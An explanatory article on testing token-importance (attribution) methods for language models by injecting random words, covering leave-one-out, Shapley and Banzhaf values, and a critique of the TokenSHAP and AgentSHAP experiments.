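# Testing token-importance methods with injected random words

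## Token-importance scores and why they are hard to check

Token-importance methods score each part of a text by how much it influenced a language model's reply. Developers use the scores to decide how far to trust an answer, to debug the model's mistakes and to rewrite the instructions they give it. In the injection test, a tester checks a method by inserting random words into a real text and seeing whether the method scores them lower than the original words.

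A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?", a line from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants* whose well-known answer begins with "No". The prompt splits into eight tokens: "Is", "this", "the", "Kr", "usty", "Kr", "ab" and the question mark. The model in the post gives "No" a probability of about 36%, more than any other token. Token-importance methods are also called attribution methods, a wider name that covers similar procedures for images and tables. For this prompt, such a method returns an importance score for each of the eight tokens. In the post's version, a positive score means that the token's presence raised the probability of "No", and a negative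 score means that it lowered the probability.

Tokens are awkward units for a human reader, so some methods score whole words or longer pieces. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) score entire requirements within a programming prompt because, they argue, developers do not reason one token at a time. Methods also differ in how they treat the output. If a method relates every input token to every output token, a six-token reply to the Krusty Krab question yields 48 scores. Many methods instead compare whole replies and give each part of the prompt a single score.

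### Four families of method

The most direct way to test whether a word mattered is leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, which deletes the word, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. If $N$ is the set of all words in the prompt and $v(S)$ is a number that describes the output when the prompt contains only the words in $S$, the leave-one-out score of word $i$ is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. The number $v$ can be the probability of "No" or, if the provider of a closed model doesn't reveal probabilities, the similarity between the new reply and the original one. Some methods mask the word or replace it with a plausible substitute instead of deleting it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many random groups of words, fits a linear regression to the results and uses the coefficients as scores. None of these methods needs access to the model's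 internals, but every altered prompt requires another run.

Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output would change if those numbers shifted slightly. The simplest score is the length of the gradient vector, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. But the effect of a tiny shift is a poor estimate of the whole word's effect, so integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from an all-zero embedding to the real one. Long replies are harder to score. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that the method must compute new scores at each step of the reply, and that noise can accumulate along the way.

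Attention weights are numbers that the model computes anyway. In each layer, each position in the text gathers information from the tokens it can see, in proportion to weights that add up to one:

$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$$

Here $q$ is a vector for the position gathering information, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors for token $i$ ($v_i$ is unrelated to the $v(S)$ above), and $d$ is their dimension. Reading $\lambda_i$ as an importance score takes almost no extra computation. But attention passes on the product $\lambda_i v_i$, so a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes very little, and later layers mix the result again. Huang and Chan therefore warn that a token's weight need not reflect its contribution, and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) calls attention-based scores simple but often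 unreliable.

Finally, one can ask a language model to rate the words. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) asks for a list of the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment of a paragraph. This needs only one extra call and no special access to the model. However, the ratings are generated text rather than measurements, and nothing in the procedure ties them to the computation that produced the original answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) likewise distinguishes justifying an output from isolating the inputs that influenced it.

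### The Shapley value

Leave-one-out overcounts when words have an effect only in combination. Suppose that a prompt consists of two words, "Krusty" and "Krab", and that the model recognises the restaurant only when it sees both. Let $v$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Deleting either word lowers $v$ from 1 to 0, so each word scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, although the total effect is only 1. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses a case with these values to prove that leave-one-out scores need not add up to the total effect. Redundant words cause the opposite problem. In "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", an example from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022), removing any one adjective does not change the predicted sentiment, so all three seem unimportant.

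The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a rule for dividing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game, deals with both cases by looking at every subset of the words. For word $i$ in a prompt of $n$ words it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of word $i$, the change when it is added to the words in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$ in a random shuffle of all $n$ words. A word's Shapley value is therefore its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the words could be added. These orders affect only the averaging, since the model always receives the chosen words in their usual sequence.

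With two words, both weights are 1/2. "Krusty" adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes after "Krab", so it gets 0.5. "Krab" also gets 0.5, and the total is now 1, as it should be. If the two words are synonyms and either alone is enough, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each again gets 0.5. Leave-one-out would give both of them zero.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms at once. The scores must add up to the total effect, which for a prompt means the difference between the full prompt and the empty one. Two words that contribute equally to every subset must score the same. If one adds two games together, the scores must add too. The remaining axiom concerns words that do nothing, and the injection test leans on it:

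$$\text{if } v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) \text{ for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}, \text{ then } \phi_i = 0$$

Such a word is a null player. The condition is demanding because the word must make no difference in any subset, including fragments like "the Krab?" that nobody would type. Naudot and colleagues show that leave-one-out also satisfies the axiom. However, it also gives zero to some words that are not null players, such as every adjective in the film review.

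Exact computation is rarely possible because it requires running the model on every subset of the tokens. Eight tokens have 256 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Practical methods such as TokenSHAP therefore sample subsets. TokenSHAP's inventors devised the injection test for it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation, such as a set of token-importance scores, plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will believe it. Word ratings from a language model could easily be explanations of this kind. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on trillions of tokens of human writing rewards human-like answers, and so plausible ones.

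Scores that are faithful to a model can look wrong to a human reader, because models do not read as people do. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage and then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64% of cases. Faithful scores for many of those answers would give the question little weight, which a human reader would think absurd. Words that human annotators have marked as important therefore cannot serve as an answer key for faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether agreement with such annotations was correlated with a measure of faithfulness, using three models and about 400 examples for each. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 in every case. A sample of that size could miss a weak link, and the measure of faithfulness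 has its own problems, but a strong link would have shown up.

### Why there is no answer key

Neither human judgement nor inspection of the model can supply the right scores for a natural prompt. Zhou and Shah consider evaluating explanations an ill-posed task, because people want explanations when they do not know the model's reasoning, and so they have no reasoning to compare the explanations with. Access to the model's weights does not solve this, since billions of parameters contain no list of which words mattered.

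Even a complete account of the computation would not settle the scores, because influence is always relative to a baseline. Compared with an empty prompt, "Krusty" and "Krab" should each get half the credit, but if the baseline already contains "Krusty", all the credit goes to "Krab". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes this point with the product of two numbers and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It also cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is error and some arises because the methods measure different things, but nobody can tell how much comes from each without knowing the correct scores.

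### Checking scores by deletion

Researchers have therefore fallen back on an indirect check. If the scores are right, removing the top-scored words should change the output a great deal. The standard measure, comprehensiveness, removes the words of a text $x$ one after another, starting with the highest score, and averages the drop in the model's prediction $f$:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\bigr]$$

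where $L$ is the number of words and $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ is the text without its $l$ top-scored words. A companion measure, sufficiency, starts from nothing and adds the top-scored words back. Both are still in use: *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to six language models.

This check is problematic because it deletes words and measures how the output changes, which is also how a whole family of attribution methods computes its scores. Ju and colleagues observe that when the check deletes only one word, it is the same as leave-one-out. They argue that it measures how closely one attribution method resembles another. They tested this on a sentiment classifier with leave-one-out, Marg and HEDGE, and varied how the check altered the text. Marg replaces a word with likely substitutes, while HEDGE replaces the other words with padding. Higher scores are better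 in every row.

| What the check does | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes top-scored words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces top-scored words with likely substitutes | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Pads out low-scored words | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best under the alteration that most resembles its own. The margin in the middle row is thin, but Zhou and Shah prove a similar result, that leave-one-out is optimal by construction on two published deletion measures. They also searched directly for the word ranking that does best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency together. The ranking they found had a comprehensiveness of 0.740, against 0.682 for LIME, the best existing method they tried. A random ranking still got 0.218, because removing enough words disrupts a sentence whichever words they are.

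That last figure points to a separate weakness of deletion checks. A prompt with missing words is unlike the text the model was trained on, so the output may change because the text is broken, even if the missing words were unimportant. Basu and Chakraborty kept the top-scored fifth of the words, removed the rest, and counted how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random fifth. For attention scores from the model Llama-3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the top-scored words did better 86.4% of the time. When they filled the gaps with words from other texts instead of closing them, the figure fell to 42.6%, which is worse than chance. This was their most extreme case. Filling the gaps changed whether the result met their threshold for positive evidence in only five of 28 such comparisons. Deletion checks measure how the model responds to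 damaged text, and it is uncertain how far that applies to the intact prompt.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, obtain correct scores to test against by building artificial images, tables and time series in which they can remove a part cleanly and measure its effect. Testers can't do this with an ordinary prompt, but they can add text that should have little or no effect on the output. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, put random words at random places in real prompts and expected a good method to score them low. Vitale and colleagues later did the same with longer pieces of text, chosen so that the model's output stayed the same. In both versions, the tester assumes that the correct score of the added text is at or near zero, and can therefore check the scores given to that text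 but not those given to the original words.

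## The injection test as first published

Horovicz and Goldshmidt used the injection test to compare TokenSHAP with two simpler scorers. They posted their paper in July 2024 and presented a revised version at a workshop that November. Both versions report the same experiment, but they describe TokenSHAP differently, and the differences affect the score of a word that has no influence.

### How TokenSHAP scores a word

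TokenSHAP needs only the model's replies. It first records the reply to the full prompt, which in the injection test includes the injected words. It then deletes some of the words, runs the model on the remaining ones and measures how similar the new reply is to the recorded one. It repeats this for other subsets of the words. If $r(S)$ is the reply to the words in $S$, the similarity is

$$v(S) = \cos\bigl(\text{TF-IDF}(r(S)),\ \text{TF-IDF}(r(N))\bigr)$$

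TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is the word's count in the text, weighted more heavily if few other texts contain the word. The cosine of two lists is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

Suppose the full prompt produces "No, this is Patrick" and a shortened prompt produces "No, this is Squidward". Three of the four words match, so the similarity would be 0.75 with equal word weights. TF-IDF lowers it because the two names are the rarer words. The reply "Wrong number" would get a similarity of 0, although it gives much the same answer as the original reply. A word in the prompt can therefore look important because removing it changes the phrasing of the reply, even if the content stays the same. Horovicz and Goldshmidt leave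 measures that better capture meaning to future work.

The score of word $i$ is the difference between two averages:

$$\phi_i = \text{mean of } v(S) \text{ over subsets with } i \;-\; \text{mean of } v(S) \text{ over subsets without } i$$

If replies stay close to the original when the word is present and drift away when it is absent, the score is high.

### Why the difference of averages is not the Shapley value

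Horovicz and Goldshmidt call this difference an estimate of the Shapley value, but it converges on something else. A prompt of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets. Half of them contain word $i$, and each of these has a partner that is identical except that word $i$ is missing. If TokenSHAP ran all the subsets, both averages would have $2^{n-1}$ terms, and pairing the terms gives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

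This is the Banzhaf value, named after John Banzhaf, who used it in the 1960s to measure voting power. The bracket is the same marginal contribution as in the Shapley value, but here every subset has equal weight. (TokenSHAP never runs the empty prompt, so even a complete run differs slightly from this formula. With eight tokens, one of the two averages has 127 terms instead of 128.)

With two words, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal, since both give each subset a weight of 1/2. With three words they can differ. Suppose a prompt consists of "Krusty", "Krab" and "restaurant", and $v$ is 1 if the model's input contains "Krusty" and at least one other word, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 2/3 for "Krusty" and 1/6 for each of the others, which add up to the total effect of 1. The Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1.25. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives "Krusty"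 0.6, still less than its Shapley value of 2/3, and the other words 0.2 each.

The difference grows with prompt length. In a prompt of 20 words, the Shapley value gives the same total weight to each possible number of other words included, from 0 to 19. Subsets with 6 to 13 of the other 19 words therefore get 40% of its weight, but they get about 94% of the Banzhaf value's weight because most subsets are that size. The Banzhaf value thus depends mainly on how a word affects prompts that are already missing much of their text.

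If a word is a null player, every bracket in the sum is zero, so its Banzhaf value is zero too. In the injection test, either value would therefore give an ideal injected word the right score if the tester could run all the subsets.

The July 2024 text did describe a genuine Shapley estimator. Horovicz and Goldshmidt wrote that they pick a subset size $k$ at random, pick a random subset of that size without word $i$, measure how much adding the word changes $v$, and average many such changes. A given subset of size $k$ then comes up with probability

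$$\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{k!\,(n-1-k)!}{(n-1)!} = \frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}$$

which is exactly the Shapley weight. However, the step-by-step algorithm printed in the same version already used the difference of averages. In November they rewrote the text to match the algorithm, and the table of results stayed the same.

### The leave-one-out case

Since the number of subsets doubles with every added word, users of TokenSHAP choose a sampling ratio $r$ between 0 and 1. The method always runs the $n$ subsets that lack exactly one word. In the July algorithm, it then adds random subsets until the total reaches $(2^n - 1)\,r$. In the November algorithm, the total is

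$$\min\bigl(n,\ \lfloor (2^n - 1)\,r \rfloor\bigr)$$

This total cannot exceed $n$, and there are already $n$ leave-one-out subsets, so the algorithm as printed never runs any other subset, whatever ratio the user chooses.

The formula may contain a misprint. An adaptation of TokenSHAP for financial news, shared on Hugging Face, has a similar line with a separate limit (1,000 subsets by default) in place of $n$. Even if the formula is misprinted, the leave-one-out case would still matter, because the default sampling ratio in this version of TokenSHAP is zero, which also leaves only the leave-one-out subsets.

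The score then has a simple form. Let $s_i$ be the similarity after deleting word $i$, and let $T$ be the sum of all $n$ similarities. Word $i$ is present in $n-1$ of the runs, whose similarities add up to $T - s_i$, and absent from one run, whose similarity is $s_i$. So

$$\phi_i = \frac{T - s_i}{n-1} - s_i = \frac{T - n s_i}{n-1} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(\bar{s} - s_i)$$

where $\bar{s} = T/n$ is the average similarity. A word gets a positive score if deleting it changes the reply more than deleting a typical word does. The ranking is the same as for ordinary leave-one-out, in which word $i$ scores $1 - s_i$. TokenSHAP in this form also gives redundant words too little credit, which is one of the problems that the Shapley value is meant to solve.

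Suppose a prompt has three original words and one injected word. Deleting each original word in turn gives similarities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and deleting the injected word leaves the reply unchanged. Then $n = 4$ and $T = 3.0$.

| Word | Similarity after deletion | Raw score | Minus the lowest score | Divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | 0.4 | 0.467 | 0.800 | 0.6 |
| Original 2 | 0.7 | 0.067 | 0.400 | 0.3 |
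| Original 3 | 0.9 | −0.200 | 0.133 | 0.1 |
| Injected | 1.0 | −0.333 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

The injected word has a raw score of −0.333, even though removing it did not change the reply. Leave-one-out raw scores always add up to zero, so some must be negative unless all the words tie. The third original word also has a negative score, although removing it did change the reply.

### Normalising the scores

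Horovicz and Goldshmidt state that they normalise the scores but do not give a formula. Dividing the scores by their sum would not work in the leave-one-out case, because the sum is zero. The last two columns of the table avoid this problem by subtracting the lowest score from all of them and then dividing by the new sum. When at least one deletion leaves the reply unchanged, as here, each final score is the word's share of the total leave-one-out effect.

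Later code and results point to more than one rule for scaling the scores. The financial adaptation of TokenSHAP subtracts the lowest score but divides by the range. The scores in the example would then be 1, 0.5, 0.167 and 0, and the gap between the average original word and the injected word would be 0.556 instead of 0.333. *mllm-shap* (Muszyński, Pozorski and Ganzha, 2026) extends TokenSHAP to models that process speech as well as text. It gives scores for the six words of a short dialogue, "Who are you?" and "Can you repeat?". These scores add up to 1 and the lowest is exactly 0, which is consistent with subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the sum. In another of the paper's examples, however, the lowest score shown is 0.080. The rule that produced the 2024 results therefore remains uncertain.

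Either rule makes a score of zero hard to interpret. If Muszyński and colleagues subtracted the lowest score, some word had to get zero, however much it influenced the model's reply. They take the zero for "are" in "Who are you?" to mean that the verb did not drive the reply, but it may mean only that the verb had the lowest score. In the injection test, a normalised score of zero likewise shows only that no other word in the prompt scored lower.

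### Noise from the model and from sampling

The worked example assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Naudot and colleagues point out that developers deliberately let language models vary their replies in most applications, and that the guarantees of the Shapley value then no longer hold. Suppose the injected word still has no influence, but random variation lowers the reply's similarity from 1.0 to 0.85. With the subtract-and-divide rule, the four scores become 0.667, 0.267, 0 and 0.067, so the injected word now outranks the third original word. Muszyński and colleagues avoid this by making the model choose the most probable token at every step. Horovicz and Goldshmidt do not report what setting they used.

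Adding a few random subsets introduces a different kind of noise. Suppose a prompt has one decisive word, A, and two words that do nothing, B and X. The similarity is 1 if A is present and 0 if it is absent. After the three leave-one-out runs, B and X have the same score, as they should. If one more run is added and it contains only B, then X scores 0 and B scores −0.667. If it contains only X, the scores are swapped. Which of the two irrelevant words looks less important depends only on chance, because the runs with a word and the runs without it also differ in which other words they contain. An estimator that compared runs differing only in the word being scored would give both words zero every time.

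An experiment by Horovicz and Goldshmidt fits this explanation. They compared scores sampled at several ratios with scores calculated from all the subsets. When they always included the leave-one-out runs, the scores at ratios of 0 and 0.1 were about as close to the full calculation as those at somewhat higher ratios, or slightly closer. The extra sampled runs improved accuracy only at ratios of 0.4 and above. They attributed the poor results at low ratios to noise. They do not specify whether the full calculation used Shapley weights or the difference of averages, so the experiment shows that the scores converge, but not that they converge to Shapley values.

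Muszyński and colleagues compared estimates with exact Shapley values on 27 inputs of nine or ten tokens. At every sample size they tried, TokenSHAP-style random sampling was less accurate than a method that concentrates its runs on the groups of subsets whose results vary most. That method reached a mean accuracy above 90% with 30% of the subsets.

### The 2024 experiment

For the injection test, Horovicz and Goldshmidt took random prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for language models, and inserted random words at random places. "Give three tips for staying healthy" might become "Give three lantern tips for staying healthy". They then scored every word with three procedures. The first assigned random scores. The second, which they call "Prompt Engineer", gave the language model Llama 3 some worked examples and asked it to rate the words. The third was TokenSHAP.

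They compared the mean scores of the original and injected words, and the standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores are spread. In both columns below, a positive number means the original words had the higher value.

| Procedure | Difference in mean score | Difference in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random scorer | 0.017 | −0.017 |
| Llama 3 asked to rate words | 0.019 | −0.001 |
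| TokenSHAP | 0.033 | 0.011 |

Horovicz and Goldshmidt conclude that TokenSHAP "significantly excelled" and was "the most reliable method". The order of the means supports this conclusion, and so does the sign of TokenSHAP's second figure. The scores of original words should be widely spread, because some words matter much more than others, while the scores of irrelevant words should cluster near the bottom.

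Horovicz and Goldshmidt report no significance test, and readers cannot run one because they don't give the number of prompts, the number of injected words or the standard deviations. They also don't state the sampling ratio or name the model whose replies TokenSHAP explained, although the example in their software package uses Llama 3. They claim improvements across several model architectures, but the table has only one row for each procedure.

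The random scorer uses no information about the model or about which words are original, so both of its differences should be close to zero. Instead, its difference in means is half as large as TokenSHAP's, and its difference in standard deviation is larger in magnitude than TokenSHAP's. A small sample or the way of averaging across prompts could produce such a gap. Whatever the cause, it may have affected the other two rows as well. TokenSHAP's lead over the random scorer is 0.016, slightly less than the random scorer's own difference in means. Llama 3's lead is only 0.002, too little to show that its ratings were better than random.

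A gap of 0.033 is also hard to judge without knowing the length of the prompts. Suppose the scores for each prompt add up to 1. A perfect method would give every injected word zero, so the gap would equal the average score of the original words, which is $1/m$ for $m$ original words. That is about 0.167 for the six-word instruction about staying healthy, 0.1 for ten original words and 0.033 for thirty. TokenSHAP's result could therefore be close to perfect on long prompts or rather poor on short ones. If the scores instead run from 0 to 1 within each prompt, a gap of 0.033 would be small at any length.

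Neither of the rival methods measures the model's response to a changed prompt, so the experiment also cannot show whether TokenSHAP improves on simpler methods that do. The most informative comparison would have been with ordinary leave-one-out. If TokenSHAP ran only the leave-one-out subsets, as the November algorithm implies, its Shapley-inspired calculation would have ranked the words of each prompt exactly as leave-one-out does.

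In their abstract, Horovicz and Goldshmidt claim that TokenSHAP consistently improves on existing methods in agreement with human judgement, faithfulness and consistency. The paper contains only two experiments, the injection test and the study of sampling ratios, and neither involves human judges. Only the injection test compares TokenSHAP with other ways of scoring words, so the evidence for these broader claims has to come from its table.

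Finally, they did not report checking whether the injected words had changed the replies, as Vitale and colleagues later did.

### From random words to irrelevant tools

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applied the same idea to agents, which are language models that can call outside programs, known as tools, such as a calculator or a stock-price service. It leaves the user's request intact, varies which tools the agent has, and scores each tool by how much the agent's response depends on having it. An irrelevant tool made available to the agent is the equivalent of the injected word.

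AgentSHAP differs from TokenSHAP in two technical ways. It compares responses using embeddings from an OpenAI model instead of TF-IDF, so a change of wording counts for less than a change of meaning. It also calculates the final scores with the Shapley formula, including the proper weights. With $n$ tools and sampling ratio $\rho$, it runs the $n$ leave-one-out sets and then $\rho\,(2^n - n - 1)$ random sets. For eight tools and a ratio of 0.5, this is about 130 runs instead of 256. For each set of other tools, the Shapley formula needs the response both with and without the tool being scored, and at a ratio of 0.5 one of the two is often missing. Horovicz does not explain how the algorithm fills these gaps.

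The test used GPT-4o-mini as the agent and requests from API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools and a record of which tool each request needs. Horovicz started with three core tools: a calculator, a stock-price lookup and a Wikipedia search. She then added four tools irrelevant to the requests, for setting alarms, setting reminders, playing music and booking hotels. The tool that the request needed had a mean score of 0.53, against 0.07 for the irrelevant tools. It also had the highest score for six of the seven requests.

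Seven requests are very few, but luck is an unlikely explanation. A scorer that picked one of the seven tools at random would get at least six of the seven requests right about once in 19,000 attempts. But picking out the calculator for an arithmetic question is easy, and a log of the tools the agent called might do it equally well. Horovicz argues that such logs do not show how much each tool contributed to the response. The experiment included no log or other method for comparison.

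The sevenfold ratio is not comparable with the 0.033 gap for TokenSHAP. The 2024 experiment averaged over all the original words, including words like "for" that may have mattered very little. The tool experiment compared the irrelevant tools with only the one tool each request needed, leaving out the other two core tools. If the seven scores add up to no more than 1, as exact Shapley values would here, those two tools averaged at most about 0.095. That is close to the added tools' 0.07, as expected, since neither a stock-price lookup nor an alarm clock helps with arithmetic. The experiment separates needed tools from unneeded ones, whether or not the tester added them.

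Horovicz also repeated the scoring to see how stable it was. With only the three core tools available, the calculator's score for the request "Calculate (5+6)*3" ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 over three runs. The calculator scored highest each time, but the range of 0.24 is more than three times the average score of an irrelevant tool, 0.07. That average may therefore reflect random variation more than any real influence.

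Tools have one advantage over words in a test like this, because removing a tool does not damage the text the model reads. An agent with six tools instead of seven still receives an intact request and an ordinary list of tools.

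## When an injected word is really unimportant

A reader can see that "lantern" is irrelevant to the request in "Give three lantern tips for staying healthy". The model may still respond to the word, perhaps by recommending a lantern for evening walks. If it does, a faithful attribution method should give "lantern" a high score, but the injection test would count that score as a mistake. The test's fairness therefore depends on whether the injected words, besides being irrelevant to the request, also have little effect on the model's output.

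### Four meanings of "unimportant"

In the loosest sense, a word is irrelevant if a reader who understands the task would say it has no bearing on the answer. The other three senses concern the model. A word is deletable if removing it from the full prompt doesn't change the output. It is a null player if adding it changes nothing, whichever subset of the other words is present. It is distribution-neutral if removing it from the full prompt leaves the probability of every possible reply unchanged.

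| Meaning | How a tester could check it |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Ask a reader |
| Deletable | Run the model with and without the word |
| Null player | Run the model on all $2^n$ subsets of an $n$-word prompt |
| Distribution-neutral | Compare the probabilities of the replies, or sample many replies with and without the word |

A relevant word can be deletable, like any one of the three adjectives in the film review. The arithmetic experiments described below included irrelevant sentences that were not deletable.

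A word that looks deletable can still change the probabilities of the model's replies. Suppose an injected word lowers the probability of "No" in the Krusty Krab example from 36% to 30%, but "No" remains the most probable token. If the model always picks the most probable token, its reply still begins with "No", and the word looks deletable. If the model samples its replies, about six fewer in every hundred begin with "No". A tester would need nearly a thousand replies to each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift from samples alone at the usual 5% significance level.

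Whether a word is deletable or a null player also depends on how the tester measures the output. An extra sentence in an arithmetic problem might leave the final answer the same but change the steps leading to it. A tester who compares only final answers would call the sentence deletable, while TokenSHAP's word-matching similarity would detect the different steps.

### A deletable word with a non-zero Shapley value

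Suppose a user types "Paris weather" and the tester adds the word "Hilton" at the end. The model still gives the same Paris forecast, word for word, so "Hilton" can be deleted without changing the reply. But if the attribution method deletes "weather", the remaining words are "Paris Hilton", and the model writes about a celebrity. The table gives invented similarities $v$ between the reply to each shortened prompt and the reply to the full one.

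| Other words present | $v$ without "Hilton" | $v$ with "Hilton" | Change | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| "Paris" | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1/6 |
| "weather" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| "Paris", "weather" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The bottom row is the only one that leave-one-out looks at, so it gives "Hilton" a score of zero. The Shapley value uses every row:

$$\phi_{\text{Hilton}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot(-0.3) + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 = -0.05$$

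This is the correct Shapley value, but a tester who expects zero would mark it as an error. The Banzhaf value, which weights all four rows equally, is further from zero at −0.075. If "Hilton" had raised the similarity in the second row to 0.9 instead of lowering it to 0.3, its Shapley value would have been positive, at +0.05.

Injecting "Hilton" also changes the scores of the original words. In the two-word prompt, the Shapley values are 0.7 for "Paris" and 0.3 for "weather". After the injection they are 0.65 and 0.4, although the reply to the full prompt is the same. "Weather" gains because it now also stops the model from treating the other two words as a name.

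In this example, "Hilton" still has the lowest score of the three, so a tester who only compared injected words with original ones would see nothing wrong. The example shows that a deletable word can be far from being a null player, and most real words probably aren't null players. One subset of the health prompt is "Give lantern tips", and a model given those three words will presumably write about lanterns. Such fragments matter most for methods that approximate the Banzhaf value.

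### Two injected words that cover for each other

Testers often inject several words at once, and then even the check for deletability can mislead, because words that can each be deleted alone may together have changed the reply. Suppose the tester turns the health prompt into "Give three camping tips for tent staying healthy", and the model replies with advice on keeping well at a campsite. Deleting only "camping" leaves the reply unchanged because "tent" still suggests a campsite, and deleting only "tent" leaves it unchanged because "camping" is still there.

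Suppose the original instruction counts as a single unit, and the reply to it alone has a similarity of 0.4 to the campsite reply. Suppose also that adding either or both of the injected words raises the similarity to 1, and that the reply to any prompt without the instruction has a similarity of 0. The Shapley values are then 0.8 for the instruction and 0.1 for each injected word. Leave-one-out gives both injected words zero.

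The Shapley value has detected a real influence that leave-one-out missed, but under the injection test leave-one-out gets a perfect score and the Shapley value is marked wrong twice. To find out whether several injected words are harmless, a tester has to remove all of them together and compare the reply with the reply to the original prompt.

### What random decoding does to null players

Both examples assume that the model's replies do not vary. Naudot and colleagues worked out which of Shapley's axioms still hold when the replies vary. They showed that the null player axiom holds in a limited sense. If adding a word leaves the measured value unchanged for every subset of the other words, that word's score is zero. They call this an "if observed, then guaranteed" property.

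Under random decoding, even a word that has no effect on the probabilities of the replies in any subset will usually get a score that depends on chance. Runs with and without the word will usually produce different replies, so the measured values differ and the condition of the axiom fails. If each measured value varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the word's Shapley score in a three-word prompt has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is larger in magnitude than the score of −0.05 for "Hilton". Its leave-one-out score has a standard deviation of about 0.14, because leave-one-out relies on a single comparison. Averaging over four replies to each prompt would halve these standard deviations.

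Random decoding can also push the average score of such a word above zero. This happens if a method records one reply to the full prompt, compares every other reply with it, and counts the full prompt's own similarity as exactly 1. Suppose two separate replies to the same prompt have an average similarity of 0.85. A word with no influence then has an average leave-one-out score of 0.15. In a prompt of $n$ words, the comparison that involves the full prompt has a Shapley weight of $1/n$, so the word's average Shapley score is $0.15/n$, or 0.05 in a three-word prompt. Every word's score rises by the same amount, so this doesn't affect comparisons between injected and original words, but it does affect a test of whether injected words score zero on average.

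Naudot and colleagues considered storing the first reply to each subset and reusing it. This restores the axiom that the scores add up to the total effect. Fresh sampling breaks the axiom because each subset's value counts positively toward some words' scores and negatively toward others, and two separate draws don't cancel. Storing replies doesn't help with null players, however, because the replies with and without the word are still separate draws. Naudot and colleagues also warn that storing replies could make the model seem less variable than it is in use.

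In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini named a disease from a list of symptoms, and each method scored the symptoms by importance. The standard of comparison was the Shapley value computed with fresh replies. The version with stored replies stayed closest to this standard as the number of symptoms changed, while leave-one-out fluctuated. The standard also depended on randomly sampled replies, so no method could have matched it exactly.

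All four methods analysed satisfy the null player axiom: the Shapley value with fresh replies, the Shapley value with stored replies, leave-one-out, and a sliding-window method that computes Shapley values among neighbouring words while keeping the rest of the prompt. If a tester could inject a true null player and the model's replies didn't vary, all four would give it zero, so the test would be fair but couldn't rank them.

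### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Experiments can measure how often irrelevant text changes a model's behaviour. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems that the models of the time could usually solve. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence gives the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer of 24.

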